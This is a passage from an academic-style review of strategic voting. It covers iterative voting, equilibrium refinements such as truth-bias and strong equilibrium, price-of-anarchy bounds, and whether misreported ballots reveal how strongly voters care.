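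The two sides also disagree about whether misreports reveal how strongly people feel. When the result is uncertain, someone who likes their second choice almost as much as their first has more reason to compromise than someone who likes it much less. But if voters are sure their favourite cannot win, even a slight preference between the others gives them reason to switch, so their votes reveal much less about how strongly they feel.

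The effect of strategic reporting also depends on which kind of misreport a voting rule encourages. Burying is riskier than compromising because a compromising voter supports an option they are willing to see elected, while a burying voter may raise one they would hate to see win, and that option could win if others do the same.

If everyone strategises equally well, the objection about unequal skill no longer applies, though strategising still wastes effort. If only some people strategise, they may gain at the expense of honest people, but they can also make everyone better off. In the committee of three, if voter 2 alone had looked ahead and supported a, it would have passed by two votes to one and left everyone better off than d.

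Finally, they disagree about how often strategic reporting happens. Dowding and van Hees accept that successful manipulation is difficult in large electorates because people need to know so much about each other. If strategic reporting is rare, it does little harm, but the benefits Lehtinen describes are also smaller, and voters have less reason to do the learning that Dowding and van Hees value.

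## Whether voters who respond to one another elect better winners

Computer scientists study iterative voting to find out whether people who respond to each other's misreports settle on a good result. In iterative voting, voters see the current result and take turns changing their ballots until nobody wants to make another change. Doodle, an online tool for choosing meeting times, similarly lets people revise their choices after seeing everyone else's.

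### One move at a time

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010), in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, set out the standard model. Everyone votes for an option, usually their true favourite, and sees the count. One voter then gets a chance to switch. If switching could elect an option they prefer to the current winner, they switch to the one they like best among those they could elect. Everyone sees the new count, and another voter gets a turn. The process ends in an equilibrium, when no single voter can get a winner they prefer by switching.

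These voters see the count but not each other's rankings, can't plan together, and don't think about what others will do next. They switch votes only if doing so changes the winner.

Under plurality, the process must end if every vote counts equally and a fixed order breaks ties. The argument is simplest when everyone starts by voting honestly. Each move takes a vote from a losing option and gives it to one that then wins, so the winning score never falls. The option that lost the vote is now too far behind for one more vote to make it win, and it remains so, so nobody moves to it again. With m options and n voters, the process takes at most m × n moves.

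The guarantee can fail if some votes count for more than others, or if voters make any move that helps them rather than the one that helps most. It can also fail if voters move at the same time. Suppose c has two fixed votes and loses ties, and two other voters like c least but are voting for different favourites, a and b. Each switches to the other's favourite to stop c. Because they have only swapped votes, c still wins, and they keep swapping forever.

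Few other rules are guaranteed to converge. Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, review proofs that antiplurality also converges under a similar restriction on moves, but that every other points rule, including the Borda count, can fail to converge. They also show that voters can cycle under six well-known rules that don't use points in this way, including instant-runoff voting and Simpson's rule.

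One of their examples uses Simpson's rule with four voters. Voter 1's true ranking is B, A, C. Voters 2 and 3 rank the options C, A, B, and voter 4 ranks them B, C, A. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Voters 3 and 4 never change their ballots.

| Stage | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| Voter 2 moves | B, A, C | A, B, C | A |
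| Voter 1 moves | C, B, A | A, B, C | B |
| Voter 2 moves | C, B, A | C, A, B | C |

Voter 1 then goes back to an honest ballot, B wins again, and the cycle restarts. Voter 1's first move buried A by ranking it below C, the option voter 1 likes least. Ranked ballots allow many more moves than a single vote does, which Koolyk and colleagues think is why convergence is harder to guarantee. Their examples show that cycles can happen, but not that they are common.

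### Nine voters and a three-way tie

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) gives an example under plurality that is small enough for a reader to follow every possible sequence of moves. Ties go to the lowest-numbered option.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Option 1 | Option 3 | Option 2 |
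| 2 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 1 |
| 1 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 3 |
| 3 | Option 3 | Option 2 | Option 1 |

When everyone votes honestly, each option gets three votes, and option 1 wins on the tie-break. But option 1 is the Condorcet loser, since option 2 beats it by 6 to 3 and option 3 beats it by 5 to 4. Option 3 is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats option 2 by 6 to 3.

Suppose one of the two voters who rank the options 2, 3, 1 moves first. They switch to option 3, which takes the lead with four votes. The voter who ranks the options 2, 1, 3 likes option 3 least, so they switch to option 1. Options 1 and 3 now have four votes each, and option 1 leads again on the tie-break. Option 2's last supporter then switches to option 3, which wins by 5 to 4, and nobody can change that result alone.

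If one of option 3's supporters moves first instead, that voter switches to option 2, which then leads with four votes, against three for option 1 and two for option 3. The process ends there. Option 1's supporters get their worst result, but none of them can change it by moving.

No other first move helps the voter who makes it, so there are five possible sequences, one for each voter who could start. All five get rid of the Condorcet loser, but only two elect the Condorcet winner, option 3. The other three elect option 2 because a supporter of option 3 gave up on it too early. That voter would have done better to wait for a supporter of option 2 to move, but voters in this model don't think ahead.

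### Why a race between two goes to the majority's choice

Kavner and Xia explain such results by following the potential winners, which are the current winner and any option that one more vote would make the winner. An option that stops being a potential winner never becomes one again. In the nine-voter election, all three options start as potential winners, but the first move leaves only option 1 and the new leader.

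Once only two potential winners remain, the process elects whichever of them a majority prefers, unless voters are evenly split between them. Suppose the two are x and y, and x is winning when the process ends. Everyone voting for x prefers it to y, because x was either their favourite all along or the one they chose when they could have chosen y. Everyone who prefers y must already be voting for it, since otherwise one of them could switch and make y win. Because x has at least as many votes as y, at least as many people prefer x as prefer y.

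Iterative plurality therefore works like a runoff whose finalists depend on the honest count and on who moves first. Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues (2025), in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, describe an election with five voters and four candidates in which any of the four can win, depending on the order in which voters move. But this seems to be rare. They generated random elections with 5 to 15 voters and three to five candidates, and kept those in which at least one voter could gain by changing their vote. In most of these, only one candidate could win in the end, and in about a fifth, two could.

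### Simulations and a proof

Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013) tested how often Condorcet winners benefit when voters can repeatedly change their ballots, in *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*. They generated 10,000 elections, each with five candidates, 20 to 100 voters and a Condorcet winner. Every ranking was equally likely for every voter, an assumption known as impartial culture. Voters submitted full rankings and changed them one voter at a time, with priority for those who had wanted to make a change the longest.

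The researchers compared several simple kinds of move. In one, a voter puts their true second choice first unless the current winner is already one of their top two. In another, a voter puts first the candidate they like best among those who are above the current winner on their ballot and could win if put first.

Both moves raised plurality's Condorcet efficiency, and the second raised it more. The gain was larger in small electorates and levelled off at around 60 voters. Instant-runoff voting already had a high Condorcet efficiency, and the second move raised it above 95%. The Borda count and antiplurality did not improve.

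These moves allow compromising but rule out burying the current winner. Grandi and colleagues proved that voting rules that always elect the Condorcet winner when votes are honest continue to do so under either move. The moves only rearrange candidates whom the voter already ranks above the current winner, so they leave the current winner's head-to-head results unchanged. In the seven-voter election, Dodgson's procedure failed to elect b because a supporter of c moved b below a, which neither move allows.

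Real voters have no reason to respect such limits. A designer could enforce them by collecting everyone's rankings and having a computer make the moves. Meir and colleagues considered such a system for plurality, but noted that voters could then gain by submitting false rankings.

Mousseau and colleagues proved that iterated plurality voting with unrestricted best replies has higher Condorcet efficiency than honest plurality under impartial culture, for any number of candidates and enough voters. They give every possible sequence of moves equal weight. With this weighting, iteration elects the Condorcet winner two times in five in the nine-voter election, while honest plurality never does.

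Their proof compares the elections in which iteration elects a Condorcet winner who was behind with those in which it causes one who was leading to lose. If there are only two potential winners and the Condorcet winner is behind, that candidate will win after the voters' moves. But a Condorcet winner who starts in the lead can lose only if there are at least four potential winners. Four candidates are much less likely than two to be nearly tied, so iteration helps Condorcet winners more often than it hurts them. Kavner and Xia used similar reasoning to show that average welfare also rises under impartial culture, despite large losses in the worst cases.

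### Why the effect fades in large groups

All of these gains depend on somebody being able to change the winner alone, and that becomes less likely as a group grows. Mousseau and colleagues cite their own 2024 proof that the share of honest elections in which no single voter can usefully move tends to 1. In the later paper they measured how quickly this happens. If every way of dividing the first-place votes is equally likely, then with n voters and m candidates that share is at least

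n(n − 1) / ((n + m − 1)(n + m − 2))

With three candidates, this gives 68% for 10 voters, 82% for 20, 96% for 100 and 99.6% for 1,000. Under impartial culture, candidates tend to have almost equal support, so close ties are more common and the guaranteed share rises more slowly, taking 137 voters to pass 50%.

Iteration can't improve an election in which no voter changes their ballot. Under the first of these assumptions, iteration could change the winner in at most 0.4% of three-candidate elections with 1,000 voters. The proof that iteration raises Condorcet efficiency still holds, but the improvement shrinks towards zero.

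The winner that survives can be a very bad one. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 30 | b | c | a |
| 30 | c | b | a |

Both b and c would beat a by 60 to 40, so a is the Condorcet loser. But a leads each of them by ten votes, so no single voter can change the result, and a stays elected. If eleven of c's supporters switched to b together, b would win. The seven-voter election has the same problem if ties go to a.

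This contradicts Mousseau and colleagues' corollary that a Condorcet loser can never win under iterative plurality. They derive it from the result about races between two potential winners, but here a is the only potential winner, and they note elsewhere that a sole potential winner is bound to win. The corollary does hold when at least one rival starts within one vote of winning. Their proof about Condorcet efficiency doesn't rely on the corollary.

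### Voters who follow the polls

A supporter of a third party may abandon it without expecting their own vote to decide the election. *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information* (Reijngoud and Endriss, 2012) models some voters as "pragmatists", who look at a poll and support whichever of the front-runners they like best. Because pragmatists don't consider whether their own switch would change the winner, they will switch in an electorate of any size.

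Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, explain why voters might behave like this. Each voter thinks the true count could differ from the poll by up to r votes in total. If the race is still open and their current choice couldn't win in any of those counts, they switch to their favourite among the options that could.

In one example, a poll shows 45 votes for a, 40 for b and 15 for c, and a wins ties. One c supporter prefers b to a. If r, the voter's uncertainty about the count, is below 5, the voter thinks only a can win and has no reason to abandon c. If r is between 5 and 30, b could win but c could not, so the voter switches to b. If r is 31 or more, even c seems to have a chance, so the voter stays with c. People therefore vote strategically when they are moderately uncertain, and honestly when they are very sure or very unsure of the count.

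The researchers tested how this affects results by running simulations with 108 ways of generating preferences, including impartial culture, single-peaked preferences and models that produce groups of like-minded voters. They drew 200 elections from each and ran every election 100 times, with voters moving in different orders. As r increased, the amount of strategic voting rose and then fell. The quality of the winner followed the same pattern in almost every case, measured by either how often the Condorcet winner won or total welfare in Borda points. Winners were best at or near the value of r that produced the most strategic voting.

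A few measures didn't improve. Strategic voting usually didn't bring results closer to those of Simpson's rule, and in the models with like-minded groups it did not generally make the Borda winner more likely to win. But when preferences were single-peaked, it moved plurality's results closer to those of the strategy-proof rule that elects the middle voter's favourite.

The researchers also used real preferences from three German pre-election polls and 225 other sets of rankings. In one of the German polls, strategic moves replaced the plurality winner with the Condorcet winner for every r from 1 to 30. In the other two, the winner stayed the same. Most of the other sets of rankings had a clear winner and led to few moves or none. Where the winner changed, the new one was usually the Condorcet winner.

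A tie for second place remains difficult even for these voters. Suppose the count is 40, 30 and 30, a wins ties, and everyone has the same r. If r is below 10, only a seems able to win. If r is above 10, all three do, so everyone stays with their favourite. Somebody moves only when r is exactly 10. A c supporter who sets their own vote aside then sees 30 votes for b and 29 for c, so b seems able to win and c does not. Once that voter switches, b is ahead of c and the other c supporters follow. If voters differ in how uncertain they are, one such voter can start the others moving.

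### When everyone answers the same poll

In a real campaign, many people read the same poll and respond at the same time, which can cause an endless cycle in the original model. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, found that voters usually avoid this cycle if they allow for small errors in the count. In their model, each voter imagines that every other ballot has a tiny chance of changing, and considers the most likely ways their own vote could matter.

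Suppose an honest poll gives candidate a 40 votes, b 32 and c 28. If four of a's supporters switched to b, a and b would tie, and one more vote would decide between them. A vote from one of c's supporters could bring c level with a only if six of a's supporters switched to c. If each switch is very unlikely, six switches are far less likely than four, so c's supporters consider only the contest between a and b.

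Weigel and colleagues proved that voters settle after one round of changes if everyone answers the first poll honestly and the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes. Everyone then backs whichever of the top two candidates they prefer, and nobody wants to change their vote again. With three candidates, a lead of two votes is enough.

In this model, a large electorate makes the process more reliable, because close races for second place become rarer as the number of voters grows. In the original model, the rarity of close races left nobody able to move. The theorem doesn't cover an exact tie for second place, such as a split of 40, 30 and 30. Voters may also cycle when candidates are nearly level. In one six-voter election, for example, the lead keeps passing between two candidates.

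Where the theorem applies, the result is the same as a runoff between the two poll leaders. On the Condorcet standard, this is never worse than honest plurality. A Condorcet winner who leads the first poll still wins, and one who is second wins instead of losing. One who is third loses, but would also have lost an honest plurality vote. A Condorcet loser can't win, because the other poll leader would beat them.

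The winner may still be far from the best available. In an invented example, 40 voters rank the candidates A, C, B, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, B, A. A would win an honest plurality vote. After an honest poll, C's supporters switch to B, who beats A by 60 to 40. But in head-to-head votes, C would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

Voters also have to report their true favorites in the first poll. In the earlier election where C's 40 supporters voted for A or B out of habit, a poll of how people planned to vote would have shown no support for C, so C's supporters would have had no reason to return to C. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein found that strategic moves also led to better winners when their simulations started from random votes, but votes cast out of habit aren't random.

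### What evidence would settle it

The main uncertainty is whether voters in large groups behave more like those in the original model or like those who follow polls. The German data don't show which, because people supplied the preferences but a computer made the strategic moves. To find out, researchers would need to record how each member of a large group ranks all the candidates before a campaign, show the members a series of polls, and track how they planned to vote after each one.

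If people switch votes only when their own vote would change the winner, almost nobody in a group of thousands should switch. If they follow polls, supporters of trailing candidates should switch in large numbers when there is a clear runner-up, and much less often when second place is tied. Researchers could also use the rankings to identify the honest plurality winner and any Condorcet winner, and then check whether the switching improved the result. Laboratory elections come closest to this design because experimenters can assign people's preferences and control which polls they see, though usually in much smaller groups.

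## How good or bad voting equilibria can be

Studies of iterative voting follow a group from its honest ballots to a point where nobody wants to switch. Researchers can also ask which results are stable, regardless of how the group reached them, and how good the best and worst of these are. The basic test of stability is Nash equilibrium, where no single voter can gain by switching.

In voting, this test rules out almost nothing. Suppose all seven voters in the election between a, b and c vote for a, including the four who like it least. If one of them switches, a still wins six to one, so nobody has a reason to switch alone. This would be true even if all seven liked a least. Bailey and Tovey (2024) prove in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections* that with three or more voters, every candidate wins in some plurality equilibrium, whatever the voters want.

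The price of anarchy is therefore not very informative about plurality if it covers every Nash equilibrium. The worst equilibrium could elect nobody's favourite even when honest voting would elect everyone's favourite. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, thought this could happen only if all the voters behaved senselessly at the same time. Researchers exclude such cases by adding assumptions about how people vote, known as refinements.

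### A slight preference for honesty

One refinement, truth-bias, assumes that people vote honestly unless voting dishonestly gets them a better result. This removes the equilibrium in which everyone votes for a party they hate. No single voter can change that result, so each would vote for their favourite instead.

Thompson, Lev and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, measured how much truth-bias narrows the set of possible equilibria. They generated 1,000 plurality elections, each with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences. Voters gained one unit of utility for each place higher the winner stood in their ranking, plus a millionth of a unit for voting honestly. The researchers then used a computer to search for every equilibrium in which no voter chooses a ballot at random.

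Without the bonus, each election had over a million equilibria, and any candidate could win. With it, no election had more than 30 equilibria, the median was three, and about 1% of elections had none. The candidate who would win under honest voting won in 42% of the equilibria with the bonus, compared with 22% without it, which is close to the 20% expected by chance with five candidates.

A Condorcet winner existed in 55% of the elections. Honest voting elected that candidate in 49% of all elections. At least one equilibrium did in 51%, but every equilibrium did in only 36%. Honest voting elected the candidate who maximized total welfare in 59% of elections, and at least one equilibrium did in 70%. The worst candidate by this measure won in at least one equilibrium in only 7% of elections.

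Thompson and colleagues concluded that minimising manipulation may not be important. Their figures show that very bad equilibria are uncommon under truth-bias, but they don't show that strategic voters usually do better than honest ones, because that depends on which equilibrium a group reaches.

Truth-bias narrows the possibilities much less when voters are unsure what others want. In another 50 elections, each voter knew only their own ranking and the probability of each ranking among the others. In 95% of the equilibria, only two or three candidates received any votes. Most elections had a separate equilibrium for each of the ten possible pairs of candidates, in which everyone voted for whichever of the two they preferred. A Condorcet loser cannot win such a contest. But every voter may prefer some third candidate to both, because nobody wants to waste a vote on a candidate they expect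 no one else to vote for.

### Bad equilibria that survive

Even when voters know each other's preferences, truth-bias leaves some bad equilibria. The smallest version of an example by Bailey and Tovey has five voters. Three rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them C, A, B. Honest voting elects A by three votes to two. If A's three supporters all vote for B instead, B wins by three to two. If one of them then switched back to A, there would be a two-two tie between B and C. If C wins ties, that voter would get their last choice, so all three keep voting for B. B therefore wins in equilibrium, even though all five voters prefer A to B.

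In larger groups, a candidate whom nobody ranks first can defeat one whom nearly two-thirds of voters rank first. Random tie-breaking allows even worse results. Suppose four voters all rank A first, but two rank B second and C last, and the other two rank C second and B last. If the first pair votes for B and the second for C, a coin toss decides the winner. This is an equilibrium even though A, everyone's favourite, gets no votes, because any voter who switches to A makes the candidate they like least win outright.

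In *Distant Truth* (2017), Obraztsova, Lev and colleagues suggest that people care how far they depart from the truth as well as whether they do. In their example, each voter ranks six options, which earn 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points from first place to last. Eight voters rank them a, b, x, y, c, d. Another eight put d first and c last, with the other four in varying orders between them. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with 44 points to 32 for d.

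In a bad equilibrium, the first eight voters put c first to stop d, and also reorder a, b, x and y for no benefit. Options c and d then have 32 points each and a has 24, and c wins the tie. Simple truth-bias does not remove this equilibrium, because if any of the eight returned to a fully honest ballot, d would win. But if voters dislike larger lies more than smaller ones, each of the eight has a reason to restore the true order of a, b, x and y while keeping c first. Once all eight do this, a has 36 points and wins.

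Obraztsova and colleagues proved that penalising larger lies more heavily never adds equilibria to those that simple truth-bias allows, and sometimes removes some of them. The heavier penalty does not help in Bailey and Tovey's five-voter election, because the A supporters have already told the smallest lie that elects B.

### Groups that can act together

The three A supporters could escape their bad equilibrium by switching back to A together. A strong equilibrium excludes such results because no group can gain by changing its ballots together. Demeze and colleagues prefer this refinement because voters often belong to groups that vote as a bloc, sometimes on a leader's instructions.

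Strong equilibrium is a demanding test under plurality, because a majority that prefers another option to the winner can elect that option by all voting for it. With an odd number of voters, only a Condorcet winner can therefore win in a strong equilibrium, and if there is no Condorcet winner, no strong equilibrium exists. In the seven-voter election, the b supporters elected c by compromising, but that result is not a strong equilibrium because the five voters who prefer b to c could together elect b. If the c supporters vote for b instead, b wins by four to three, and no group can change its votes to get a result that all its members prefer.

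Demeze and colleagues worked out what share of a large electorate can gain when a strong equilibrium replaces the honest winner.

| Rule | Share who gain, three candidates | Share who gain, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda | One half to two-thirds | One half to nine-tenths |
| Antiplurality | One third to all | One tenth to all |

In a three-candidate plurality election, at least half of voters must gain when an equilibrium replaces the honest winner, because a majority who preferred the honest winner could vote together to bring that candidate back. At most two-thirds can gain, because the honest winner has at least a third of the first choices and all of those supporters lose.

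Under the Borda count with three candidates, a majority can also restore the honest winner by ranking that candidate first and splitting their second places between the other two. The honest ballots limit how many voters can gain from a different winner. On those ballots, each voter who gains gives the new winner at least one point more than the honest winner, and each voter who loses gives the honest winner at most two points more than the new one. Because the honest winner came first, there must be at least one loser for every two gainers.

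Antiplurality gives a majority less power. If a third of voters reject the honest winner, the other two-thirds must split their rejections equally between the two rivals just to force a tie. Up to two-thirds of voters can therefore be worse off and unable to reverse the result. But antiplurality can also let a misreport help everyone. Suppose every voter ranks the candidates b, a, c. If all vote honestly, they reject c, and a wins the tie-break against b. If one voter rejects a instead, b wins, which everyone prefers.

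Demeze and colleagues suggest that someone who fears the worst case should prefer plurality or the Borda count among these rules, while an optimist should prefer antiplurality. Their figures are limits, so they don't measure how many people usually gain. They also assume that a group able to improve the result will find its members and act together. Under plurality, that assumption alone guarantees that a majority never regrets the outcome. It excludes the election in which C's 40 supporters vote for A or B out of habit, which was a problem precisely because they could not coordinate.

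### Voting again after each elimination

A designer can also make coordination easier by changing the procedure. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2005), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, study "weakest link" voting, in which everyone votes for one candidate in each round and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out before the next round. Their example has three voters and four candidates.

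| Choice | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y | z | w |
| Second | x | x | x |
| Third | z | y | z |
| Fourth | w | w | y |

Candidate x would beat each of the others by two votes to one, but is nobody's favourite, so honest voting eliminates x in the first round. Voters who look ahead reason backwards from the last round. If x reaches it, x wins. If x drops out first, z will win, because z beats both y and w head to head and voters 2 and 3 can keep z in the race. The first round is therefore, in effect, a choice between x and z. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x, so both vote for x, who survives and wins.

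Bag and colleagues proved that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, every equilibrium of this procedure elects that candidate. When there isn't one, the winner comes from the "top cycle", the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. These results assume that voters know each other's preferences, look ahead, and never use a strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. They also assume that each vote depends only on which candidates remain.

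The guarantee fails if the first round eliminates all but two candidates, or if a candidate wins as soon as they get a majority. It also fails under instant-runoff voting, which uses a single ballot. With the preferences above and an unfavourable tie-break, honest rankings are an equilibrium in which x still drops out first. Repeated ballots let a majority protect x one round at a time, without having to coordinate a whole plan in advance.

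The International Olympic Committee used weakest-link voting to choose London as host of the 2012 Games. Madrid's vote fell from 32 in the second round to 31 in the third, even though another city had been eliminated, freeing its supporters to vote for others. The press concluded that some members had changed their minds about Madrid. Bag and colleagues showed that strategic voters with fixed preferences could have produced the same totals, but which explanation is right can't be determined from the totals alone.

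A designer who adopts the procedure also takes a risk by relying on voters to look ahead. In the three-voter example, x wins only because people vote strategically.

### The price of anarchy after an honest start

Brânzei and colleagues excluded implausible equilibria by counting only those that iterative voting can reach from honest ballots. Their measure, the additive dynamic price of anarchy, is the largest possible value of the following difference, over every set of true preferences:

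welfare of the honest winner − welfare of the worst equilibrium winner that voters can reach

A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. "Worst" includes the worst order in which voters could take their turns.

Welfare here means the number of points an option would get from honest ballots, which under plurality is the number of people whose true favourite it is. An option that starts two or more votes behind the honest winner can never win, so strategic voting under plurality loses at most one point of welfare.

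Under antiplurality with three options, the worst-case ratio of the honest winner's points to the final winner's is also 1. With four or more, it grows at least in proportion to the number of options. In Brânzei and colleagues' ten-option construction, only two of the 377 voters rank the honest winner last, but 337 rank the final winner last. The Borda count can do worse still, with a ratio that grows at least in proportion to the number of voters. Both constructions need a long and carefully arranged series of moves, so they don't show that such outcomes are likely.

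Brânzei and colleagues called their measure of welfare perhaps the most debatable part of the model. Under plurality, it counts first choices and ignores whether everyone else finds the winner acceptable or terrible. Kavner and Xia therefore gave each rank its own utility. An example based on their proof has 100 voters, with ties going to A.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
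|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A | C | B |
| 34 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 17 | C | B | A |

On honest ballots, A and B tie with 34 votes each, and A wins the tie-break. C's supporters then switch, one at a time, to whichever of A and B they prefer. More of them prefer B, who ends up winning by 50 votes to 49. Because A and B had equally many first choices, there is no loss in plurality points. But if a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a third 0, total welfare falls from 117 to 85, because B's supporters rank A second while A's supporters rank B last.

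Kavner and Xia proved that with n voters and m options, the worst total loss is at least (u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2), where u₂ is the utility of a voter's second choice and uₘ is the utility of their last choice. The worst total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of voters, so the worst loss per person does not shrink toward zero as the group gets larger.

### Why the average result is better

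Kavner and Xia showed that if every ranking is equally likely for every voter, even the worst reachable equilibrium improves total welfare on average by at least a constant amount.

The proof divides elections by the number of potential winners, meaning options within one vote of winning. If there is only one, welfare stays the same. If there are two, whichever of them the majority prefers wins.

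With n voters, the chance that exactly two options are tied or nearly tied for first place is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The voters who favour other options then decide between those two. These voters divide almost like coin tosses, so one side typically leads by a margin proportional to √n. If the tie-break had chosen the less popular option, iterative voting corrects it, and total welfare rises by an amount also proportional to √n. The expected gain from these races therefore stays roughly constant as n grows. Close races between three or more options are too rare for any losses in them to cancel out this gain.

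The constant is a total for the whole group, so the average gain per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A total gain of one unit of utility, for example, would average a tenth of a unit per person in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about preferences. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies elections with three options and only four possible rankings. Each voter's ranking is A > B > C or B > C > A with probability p each, where p is more than a third and less than a half. The other two rankings, C > B > A and C > A > B, are equally likely, and each has a probability of less than p/2.

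When B replaces A, A's supporters now lose little and B's supporters gain a lot, and the reverse happens when A replaces B. Each kind of change affects total welfare by an amount proportional to n, but the two happen almost equally often, so their effects nearly cancel, again leaving only a constant that can be positive or negative. With a large even number of voters, iterative voting raises average welfare if p is below 0.4 and lowers it if p is above 0.4. With a large odd number, iterative voting always raises average welfare.

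If adding one voter can turn an average loss into an average gain, the 2021 result is weak evidence that strategic voting helps in general. Both the loss and the gain are also tiny per person in a large group. When one option is clearly more popular than the others, the average effect shrinks exponentially towards zero as the group grows.

Bailey and Tovey consider the dynamic price of anarchy too restrictive because, under it, an election counts as safe from manipulation whenever no single voter can change the honest result, which is nearly always the case in large electorates. They prefer truth-bias, under which there is no upper limit on the ratio of voters who rank the honest winner first to those who rank the equilibrium winner first. But they also proved that when ties are broken in a fixed order and a truth-biased equilibrium changes the winner, the new winner leads by at most one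 vote. So their bad equilibria also require a very close race, though in the final ballots rather than the honest ones.

Worst cases can be a poor guide to ordinary ones in other voting systems too. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) studies people who either vote directly or pass their vote to someone else. The price of anarchy has no upper limit in this system either, but the equilibria the researchers computed came close to the best possible welfare. When everyone voted directly, welfare was only about half the researchers' upper estimate of what was possible.

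### When voters want the same thing

All of these losses arise when voters want different results. The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that the situation is much better when voters share a goal and differ only in what they know, like jurors who all want to convict only the guilty.

Suppose the members of a group share a goal and choose, from all possible plans for turning their information into votes, the one most likely to achieve it. This plan is an equilibrium, because if one member could gain by departing from it, the whole group would gain too, and a better plan would exist. The same argument applies to several members departing together, so the plan is also a strong equilibrium.

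The best voting strategy may require people to vote against their own evidence. In an invented example, three committee members choose by majority between two plans, each equally likely to be the right one. One member is an expert who judges correctly 90% of the time, and the other two judge correctly 60% of the time, all independently. If they all vote for the plan they think is right, the committee succeeds about 79% of the time. If one of the weaker members always votes for the first plan and the other always votes for the second, their votes cancel out and the expert decides, so the committee succeeds 90% of the time.

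Honest voting is also an equilibrium for this committee, because neither weaker member can improve on it alone. Another equilibrium is for everyone to vote for the first plan whatever they believe, which succeeds only half the time. A shared goal guarantees that a best equilibrium exists, but the members still have to find it.

When interests conflict, the best result for the group may not be stable. In the seven-voter election, when only a's supporters care much about the outcome, a gives the highest total welfare. But the other four voters prefer b and can elect it together, so no strong equilibrium elects a. Those four gain from electing b even though total welfare falls from 58 to 44.

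### Finding out which equilibrium people reach

These refinements make different predictions, so experiments could help choose between them. One example is a laboratory election in which a majority splits its vote between two similar candidates.

Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same preferences, then having some begin with honest ballots and others with votes for previous winners. If the starting point changes the final winner, the dynamic price of anarchy would apply only to groups that begin honestly. Researchers would then need to know how real electorates begin.

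Another experiment would let some groups talk and make joint plans. If these groups elect the Condorcet winner even when that candidate starts many votes behind, strong equilibrium describes them well. If only these groups succeed, the bounds of Demeze and colleagues apply to organised groups, and we can infer little from them about voters who act separately.

Truth-bias predicts that people compromise only when voting for their favourite would make the result worse. Researchers could test this by telling voters that one candidate has a safe lead and seeing whether supporters of hopeless candidates go back to voting for them. If many keep compromising, truth-bias is the wrong refinement for them, perhaps because they are following habit or a party's advice.

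Kavner and Xia propose testing their 2024 result by giving people preferences with p above or below 0.4. In most fairly large, randomly generated elections, no voter could change the winner, so these elections would show no difference. The experiment would need many small groups, or elections that the researchers set up as near-ties.

Ballots from real elections can't settle the question by themselves, because they don't show voters' true rankings or what each voter expected the others to do.

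## Whether strategic votes reveal how strongly people care

In most of the models so far, only the order of people's preferences affects how they vote. Voters who know how others will vote misreport whenever that gets them a better result, however small the improvement. When they are unsure what others will do, a misreport can backfire, so their vote also depends on whether they care enough about the possible gain to take the risk. Misreports can therefore carry information that honest rankings leave out, which is the basis of Lehtinen's case for strategic voting.

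### A misreport as a gamble

In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) models voters who rank three candidates under the Borda count. Each voter has utilities U₁, U₂ and U₃ for their best, second-best and worst candidates, and estimates how likely each candidate is to outscore each of the others. For example, p₁₂ is the estimated chance that the voter's best candidate gets more points than their second-best.

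A voter can bury their second choice by ranking it last. They do so if

[1 − 2|p₁₂ − ½|](U₁ − U₂) − p₁₂(1 − p₁₃)(1 − p₂₃)(U₁ − U₃) − (1 − p₁₂)(1 − p₁₃)(1 − p₂₃)(U₂ − U₃) > τ

The first term is the expected gain from electing the favourite instead of the second choice. It counts fully when the race between them looks even, and not at all when the result looks certain. The other two terms are the expected losses from electing the worst candidate instead of the favourite and the second choice, respectively. The threshold τ is the voter's reluctance to misreport.

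Suppose a voter's utilities for three candidates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the voter puts p₁₂ at 0.7, p₁₃ at 0.8 and p₂₃ at 0.7. Burying the second choice has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and an expected loss of about 0.04, a difference of about 0.20. A voter with a threshold of zero would therefore bury it. If its utility were above about 0.82, the same voter would have little to gain and would rank it honestly. A voter with a threshold of 0.25 would bury it only if its utility were below about 0.42.

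The voter can also compromise by ranking the second choice first. They do this if

[1 − 2|p₂₃ − ½|](U₂ − U₃) − p₁₂p₁₃(U₁ − U₂) > τ

A voter who compromises by backing their second choice may stop the worst candidate from winning, but risks defeating a favourite who could have won. The more a voter likes their second choice, the more likely they are to compromise and the less likely they are to bury that candidate by ranking them lower than they sincerely would.

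### Why broadly liked candidates gain

Suppose people who rank x second like it almost as much as their favourite, while people who rank y second like it little better than their worst candidate. Few voters will bury x and many will compromise on it. The reverse is true of y. Strategic voting therefore raises x's score and lowers y's, even if honest ballots would give both the same numbers of first and second places.

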